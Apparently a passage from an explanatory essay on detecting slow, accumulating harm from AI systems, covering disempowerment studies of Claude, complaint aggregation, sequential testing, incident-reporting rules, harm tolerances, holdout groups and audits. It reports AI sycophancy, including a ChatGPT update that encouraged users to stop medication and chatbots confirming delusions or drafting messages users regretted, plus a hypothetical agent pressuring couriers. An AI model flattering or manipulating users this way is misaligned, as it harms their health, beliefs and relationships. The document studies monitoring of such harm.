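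A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, Claude might confirm a delusion, judge whether a user's partner is a bad person, or write a message that the user sends word for word. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then graded the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

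More than 95% of the larger model's grades fell within one level of a human's. That is a loose test, because it counts the two as agreeing when one grades a case "moderate" and the other "severe", and the study's main figures depend on that distinction.

Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer. Rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. The overall rate would therefore fall if more programmers started using Claude, even if no one became safer.

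Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In another 0.018%, users had typically sent a message that Claude had drafted or coached and then regretted it. These figures are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot. Most of those who had adopted a false belief still held it, so they had no reason to complain.

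Satisfaction ratings could even be misleading. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of approving ratings than average. Such conversations also became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025, with the sharpest rise around June 2025. This was partly because users talked more about personal subjects, but the rate also rose within those subjects. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed, different people were leaving ratings, or users had become more willing to confide in it.

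Privacy rules confined the study by Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts, which is its most important limit for slow harm. If someone asked Claude to draft one message to a friend every day for a year, the researchers would see 365 mild conversations, even if that person could no longer write to a friend without help. They argue that such instances compound, but their method can't follow a person from one conversation to the next.

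### Why a count of risk is not a count of harm

OpenAI's count of 560,000 users with possible signs of psychosis or mania has no baseline for comparison, and some of these users may have turned to ChatGPT because they were already ill. The count therefore doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused none of the illness or a good deal of it.

A count of risky conversations can also miss harm entirely. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely, although most of them had used ChatGPT for ordinary work, which no classifier would have flagged.

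Counts are still useful for finding people who need protection. ChatGPT's replies to users with suicidal thoughts matter, no matter how many of those users would have had the thoughts anyway. Counts can also suggest where to run a proper comparison. For instance, Sharma and colleagues' results are a good reason to start with conversations about relationships.

### What complaints can show

People may also notice problems that a developer didn't think to count. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so sycophantic that it encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. Users complained online, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that the complaints worked because the fault was widespread and made for entertaining posts. A subtler fault that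 affects a small group might never attract attention. They propose a standing system that collects and combines reports about one product. The developer, a client such as a hospital, or an outside body could run it.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, show how such a system could find a group that suffers more than others. The test flags any group whose share of the reports exceeds its share of users by more than a chosen factor, β. Reports per case of harm vary between groups, so the ratio of the two shares combines two things:

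share of reports / share of users = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per case, divided by the average for all users. If it is at most *b*, the group's relative risk is at least β/*b*. Suppose newly hired couriers make up 20% of the workforce and send 35% of the complaints, so β is 35/20, or 1.75. If they send at most 1.25 times as many complaints per case as the average courier, their relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4.

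The bound depends on an assumption about *b* that can't be checked from reports alone. Suppose the agent harms only new hires, and 400 new hires and 800 other couriers are exhausted. If they are all equally likely to complain, the new hires send a third of the complaints and the ratio is 1.67. But if exhausted new hires are half as likely to complain, perhaps because they fear losing their jobs, they send 20% of the complaints, which equals their share of the workforce, so the test detects nothing unusual.

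Dai and colleagues tried their method on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. With β set at 2, one version flagged the risk in men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, in March 2021. That is a small number, but the researchers knew which side effect to examine, and they acknowledge that doctors would first have had to raise the suspicion in accounts of individual cases.

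The method did less well in some simulations based on mortgage applications, where the goal was to find groups of financially healthy applicants whom lenders were turning down unusually often. In one simulation, people in worse financial health were more likely to complain, and relative reporting reached 2.7 in the most extreme group. With β at 1.6, the least cautious version of the test tended to flag groups whose average relative risk was only 1.05. This is consistent with the bound, which guaranteed only a relative risk of at least about 0.6 (1.6/2.7).

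This relative risk compares a group with the average user, whereas the courts' version compares exposed people with unexposed people. Comparing with the average user misses steady pressure that harms every group equally. If the agent raised exhaustion from 10% to 12% in every group of couriers, each group's relative risk would be 1 and the test would flag no one. Reports can show which groups are worst affected, but detecting a rise across all groups requires an outside baseline.

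### Looking at the data again and again

A company that monitors an agent will check the agent's figures repeatedly, and each check adds to the chance of a false alarm. If it tests each quarter's new figures at the usual 5% level, it has a 34% chance of at least one false alarm in two years (1 − 0.95^8). Testing all the data so far at every check lowers that chance, because the tests share data, but it stays well above 5%.

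A sequential test sets a higher bar to allow for the repeated checks. Vaccine regulators have used one for years, called the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. At each check, it measures how much better the data fit a raised rate than the expected one. For *o* observed cases and *e* expected cases, where *o* is the larger, the simplest version calculates

*o* × ln(*o*/*e*) − (*o* − *e*)

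The alarm sounds if the result exceeds a critical value, which the analysts calculate from the number of checks they plan. For eight equal quarterly checks and a 5% overall risk of a false alarm, the critical value is about 2.5. With 1,200 exhausted couriers and 1,000 expected, the result is 18.8, so the alarm would sound in the first quarter.

That calculation treats couriers as independent and the expected 1,000 as certain. Suppose the agent is harmless, but a hard winter raises the number of exhausted couriers to 1,100. The result is 4.8 and the alarm sounds, because the test allows for chance but not for a wrong baseline.

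In *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2022) measured how much a wrong baseline matters. They used American health records from the 2009–10 swine flu vaccination campaign and chose 93 outcomes that the vaccine should not cause, such as a bruised toe, so any alarm about them was false. They checked the data monthly for nine months and compared vaccinated people either with patients from the previous year or with themselves at other times.

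| Correction | False alarms, compared with the previous year | False alarms, compared with the same people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| For repeated checks | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| For bias | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| For both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

Correcting for repeated checks alone left a false-alarm rate more than three times the intended 5%, even though the researchers had adjusted the previous year's rates for age and sex. Schuemie and colleagues corrected for bias using outcomes unrelated to vaccination. If these seemed to rise after vaccination, the comparison was biased, and the spread of the apparent effects showed how large the bias was.

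The delivery company could do the same with complaints that the messages should not cause, such as toothache and hay fever. It would express each effect as the logarithm of a relative risk and calculate

*z* = (estimate − average bias) / √(variance of the bias + variance of the estimate)

For the couriers, the estimate is ln 1.2, or 0.18, with a standard error of about 0.03. Ignoring bias, *z* is 6.3, which looks conclusive. But if the unrelated complaints showed an average bias of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.10, *z* would be 1.3, a result that a harmless agent would produce about one time in ten. Correcting for bias also makes a real harm easier to miss.

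Comparing people with themselves at different times worked best in this study, but the method suits vaccines better than agents. A vaccination happens on a known date, so the researchers could look for effects in the 28 days after it. Couriers who have received messages on every shift since they were hired have no period without messages to use for comparison, unless the company creates one.

### Why incident rules miss standing conditions

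A company that finds a slow harm may not have to report it. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) studied rules for deciding which AI incidents deserve an official response. They drew eight criteria from existing laws and from practice in fields such as public health and finance, then applied them to ten cases. Five led to escalation, two to a lower-level alert and three to no action. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but less well for harm that accumulates.

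From this, the researchers identified four causes of under-detection. They compared them with the EU's AI Act and with SB 53, a California law on the most advanced AI models, as the rules stood in April 2026.

| Cause | Example | What it would mean for the courier agent |
|---|---|---|
| The rule waits for confirmed harm | SB 53 covers the theft of a model only if death, injury or property damage follows | Nobody can confirm which couriers the messages exhausted |
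| The rule judges each incident separately | SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents together | No message would qualify |
| The threshold is legally defined but hard to test, or very high | The AI Act requires "serious harm to a person's health"; SB 53 sets limits of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | No agreed scale says when exhaustion is serious |
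| The rule expects an event | Both laws require reports of incidents | The harm has no start date to put on a form |

SB 53 wouldn't apply to a delivery company, but its $1 billion damage threshold shows the scale of harm lawmakers had in mind. At £3,000 a case, the courier agent does £2.4 million of damage a year, so it would take roughly three centuries to reach that threshold.

Gomez and colleagues contrast these laws with the EU's rules on computer failures at financial firms, which require firms to combine related incidents that share a cause. This helps with harms such as the sexualised images that the chatbot Grok made of people without their consent. Grok produced about 6,700 of these an hour at its peak, and each was an identifiable act that someone could count. Combining incidents would help less with the couriers, because thousands of acceptable messages are still acceptable when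 a regulator combines them.

The ten cases illustrate the four causes but can't show how often each occurs. The researchers also chose the cases and judged how their own criteria performed. Their case of psychological harm from chatbots escalated only after they grouped many interactions. They also report that it did not reach the required severity in any single category of harm, so the escalation seems to have depended more on judgment than on the written scale. They describe the case as about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users with risk factors for "psychosis, mania, or suicidal ideation", but OpenAI's figure of 0.07% covers only psychosis and mania. Its separate figure for suicidal planning is about twice as high.

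The fourth cause creates a dilemma for regulators. A harm that occurs everywhere all the time would either trigger incident alerts constantly, so that people learned to ignore them, or never trigger one.

### Tolerances

To avoid the dilemma, Gomez and colleagues propose setting a tolerance in advance, meaning a level of ongoing harm above which someone must act, and monitoring standing conditions against it. They take the idea from banking. Banks expect some fraud every month, so they compare their losses with a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set amount. The Bank of England also requires firms to state how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable.

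Under the proposal, developers and regulators would first agree on categories of harm, because OpenAI's "emotional reliance" and the Claude study's "disempowerment potential" overlap but differ. Developers would then measure those categories continuously instead of publishing occasional snapshots. Finally, someone would decide which changes require a report, such as a sudden spike, a sustained rise or the crossing of a fixed threshold.

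This is clearly better than waiting for an incident. For the courier agent, it would replace a vague worry about pressure with a quarterly figure and a named person who has to respond to it. But the two banking models differ in that fraud monitoring detects a change from normal, while the Bank of England's tolerance is an absolute limit. Although Gomez and colleagues include fixed thresholds in their third step, they describe the useful trigger as "not the presence of harm but an abnormal change" in it, which is the wrong emphasis for steady pressure.

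### When the harm is in the baseline

Suppose the delivery company starts measuring exhaustion on the day it switches on its agent. If the harm appears within the first quarter, the company records exhaustion at 12% for that quarter and every quarter after. An alarm set to detect change never sounds, because the baseline already includes the harm.

The table compares three kinds of alarm. The first sounds if exhaustion rises more than one percentage point above its level in the first recorded quarter, the second if it exceeds 11%, and the third if it is more than one point higher among couriers who receive the messages than among similar couriers who don't. The table does not account for chance variation.

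| What happens | Change alarm | Absolute limit | Comparison with unexposed couriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent raises exhaustion to 12% before the first measurement | Silent | Sounds | Sounds |
| The agent raises exhaustion from 10% to 12% after the first measurement | Sounds | Sounds | Sounds |
| The agent is harmless, and a hard winter raises exhaustion from 10% to 12% | Sounds | Sounds | Silent |
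| The agent is harmless, and exhaustion was always 12% | Silent | Sounds | Silent |
| The agent raises exhaustion from 8% to 10% before the first measurement | Silent | Silent | Sounds |

Only the comparison gives the right answer in every row. A change alarm can fail even if the company started measuring before launch. If the company resets the baseline each January and allows a rise of one percentage point a year, exhaustion could climb from 10% to 15% in five years without triggering the alarm. A new questionnaire can also reset the baseline by accident. OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with past ones, because its definitions and tools keep changing.

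Banks face this problem less often with fraud because they know what a fraudulent payment costs and don't have to work out whether the victim would have lost the money anyway. A bank could therefore see that its normal losses were too high. The delivery company can't tell whether 12% is too high by checking the figure more often.

### Ways to recover the missing baseline

A holdout group is a set of users a company leaves without a feature or agent so that it can compare them with the users who have it. The delivery company could choose 20 of its 200 depots at random and never switch the agent on there. A hard winter would affect both groups, so a lasting gap between them would probably come from the agent.

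The holdout must last at least as long as the harm takes to appear, and it must consist of whole depots for the same reasons as in the trial. If only a tenth of couriers were held out, the company would have about a 29% chance of detecting the two-point difference in any one quarter, so it would have to combine data from several quarters. Meanwhile, a harmful agent would exhaust about 180 extra couriers a quarter among the other 9,000. Held-out couriers might lose income if the extra jobs are worth having. They may also work for competitors whose agents send similar messages, which would make the company's agent look safer than it is.

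A staged release sacrifices less, because every depot eventually gets the agent. The company introduces it to depots in random order and compares those that have it with those still waiting. If exhaustion takes three months to develop and the release takes six weeks, every depot will have the agent before the harm appears, leaving none for comparison. Starting a quarter of the depots every three months would keep half of them unexposed until the first group had used the agent for six months. The comparison ends once every depot has the agent, so this schedule can't detect a harm that takes two years to develop.

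A company that has already released its agent everywhere can create a comparison group by withdrawing the agent from randomly chosen depots. If the rate at those depots fell from 12% to 10%, the company would learn what the change alarm had missed, although an unchanged rate would not prove the agent harmless. Withdrawal can also distress people who rely on a system, as happened at the end of Kirk and colleagues' chatbot trial. Withdrawing the agent gradually would be kinder than stopping it suddenly, but the results would take longer to interpret.

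An absolute limit needs no comparison group. The company could promise to act whenever exhaustion exceeds 11%, whatever the cause. This suits outcomes that nobody should accept, but a harmless agent could exceed the limit in a hard district while a harmful one stays under it in an easy district. The company could also meet the limit by dismissing tired couriers, or by hiring people who seem less likely to tire. Counting departures would make that harder to hide.

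A limit on exposure avoids some of these problems. The judge in New Mexico's case against Meta capped young people's monthly hours of use, a cap Meta can check from its own logs without asking anyone about their health. But a limit protects people only if it is set at the right level, which still requires evidence about harm.

The delivery company should combine these methods. It could release the agent slowly, in stages, leave a few depots without it for two years, and cap the number of messages in the meantime. A firm with 40 couriers would be too small for any of the comparisons to detect much. Small firms that rent the same agent could pool their results, or its developer could run the study across all of them.

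### The cost in privacy

Finding slow harm requires linking an agent's messages to how the people who received them fared, often over years. For couriers, this would give the employer a record of who is exhausted, who needs money and who gives in to pressure. Even to produce its weekly percentages, OpenAI has to use software to examine users' conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts.

Privacy protection also limits what researchers can discover, as in the Claude study, which was limited to single transcripts. A company can reduce this conflict by having an outside body hold the health answers and return only totals for each depot. That body could follow each courier under a code that the employer can't match to a name. It would have to combine the totals for small depots, because the employer could easily identify one exhausted courier out of three.

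Stronger protection makes the results less precise. Suppose each courier tosses a coin before answering whether they are exhausted, tells the truth on heads and answers yes on tails. Nobody can then tell whether a particular courier who answers yes is exhausted. If 56% answer yes, the true rate is about 12%, because half of the couriers said yes automatically and 12% of the other half said it truthfully. But the coin adds so much chance variation that the company would need about ten times as many couriers to match the precision of direct answers. With 10,000 couriers, it couldn't reliably detect a two-point difference this way in one quarter.

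### Who has to prove what

A tolerance also needs a rule for uncertain results. Suppose the company tolerates one extra exhausted courier per hundred. Its holdout study finds an increase of two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.8 points.

If the company has to act only when the whole interval is above the tolerance, it can carry on, and it could do so indefinitely by keeping the holdout group small, because a small group usually gives a wide interval. If it has to act unless the whole interval is below the tolerance, it must cut the messages until it has better evidence. This second rule gives companies a reason to run larger studies, but it would also block many harmless agents, particularly in small firms.

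A sensible compromise is to ask for more proof of safety as exposure grows. During a staged release to 500 volunteers, the company could continue unless there was clear evidence of harm. Before extending the agent to all 10,000 couriers for a second year, it would have to show that a large harm was unlikely. It could also plan different responses to different results, such as halving the messages while the study continued if the estimated increase was one point, and stopping them if there was clear evidence of an increase of more than two points. Writing these responses down before launch is as important as choosing the numbers.

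Setting the tolerance requires a judgment about values as well as evidence. Some couriers would accept a slightly higher risk of exhaustion for the extra income, and others would not. A majority vote among couriers wouldn't settle the matter, because those who gain may not be those who become exhausted. An opt-in system would let the tolerance apply to couriers who chose to receive the messages, provided they could refuse without penalty.

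### When only the developer holds the data

The delivery company has the message logs and the exhaustion figures, but it also profits when couriers take more jobs. If it chooses the outcome, the baseline and the tolerance, it can set all three so that the alarm never sounds. Gomez and colleagues find the same conflict of interest among AI developers, who see most hazards first but have the least reason to report them. Outsiders who could judge the harm often can't see what led to it. The researchers therefore argue for mandatory reporting.

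Voluntary reporting also gives an advantage to developers that don't measure harm. OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that critics now cite as evidence of harm, but critics have no such figures for a developer that never measured them. If publication brings only criticism, other companies will learn not to measure. A legal duty to measure the same outcomes in the same way would remove that advantage.

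A regulator should therefore set the outcome and the tolerance, after hearing from the people exposed as well as the company. The company can collect most of the data, since it runs the agent. An independent auditor should choose which depots are held out, check a sample of the raw records and publish the result. The auditor would need access to the agent's settings and to the list of people who left, because a company's figures can be accurate but cover the wrong couriers, such as only those who stayed. Where couriers work for several companies, the auditor would also have to combine the firms' data, which no single firm can do.

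Outsiders can do some of this without the company's permission. A union could survey couriers at companies that use such agents and at companies that don't. That comparison would be confounded by need, but it could justify a demand for the company's records. Couriers could also send their own message histories to a reporting system of the kind that Dai and colleagues propose.

Monitoring helps only if someone acts on what it finds. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing ChatGPT messages it had to review. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) covers a report of failures in a system meant to warn families. A regulator that sets a tolerance should also require the company to show that it has enough staff to respond, and should periodically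 test the alarm with records that contain a known harm.
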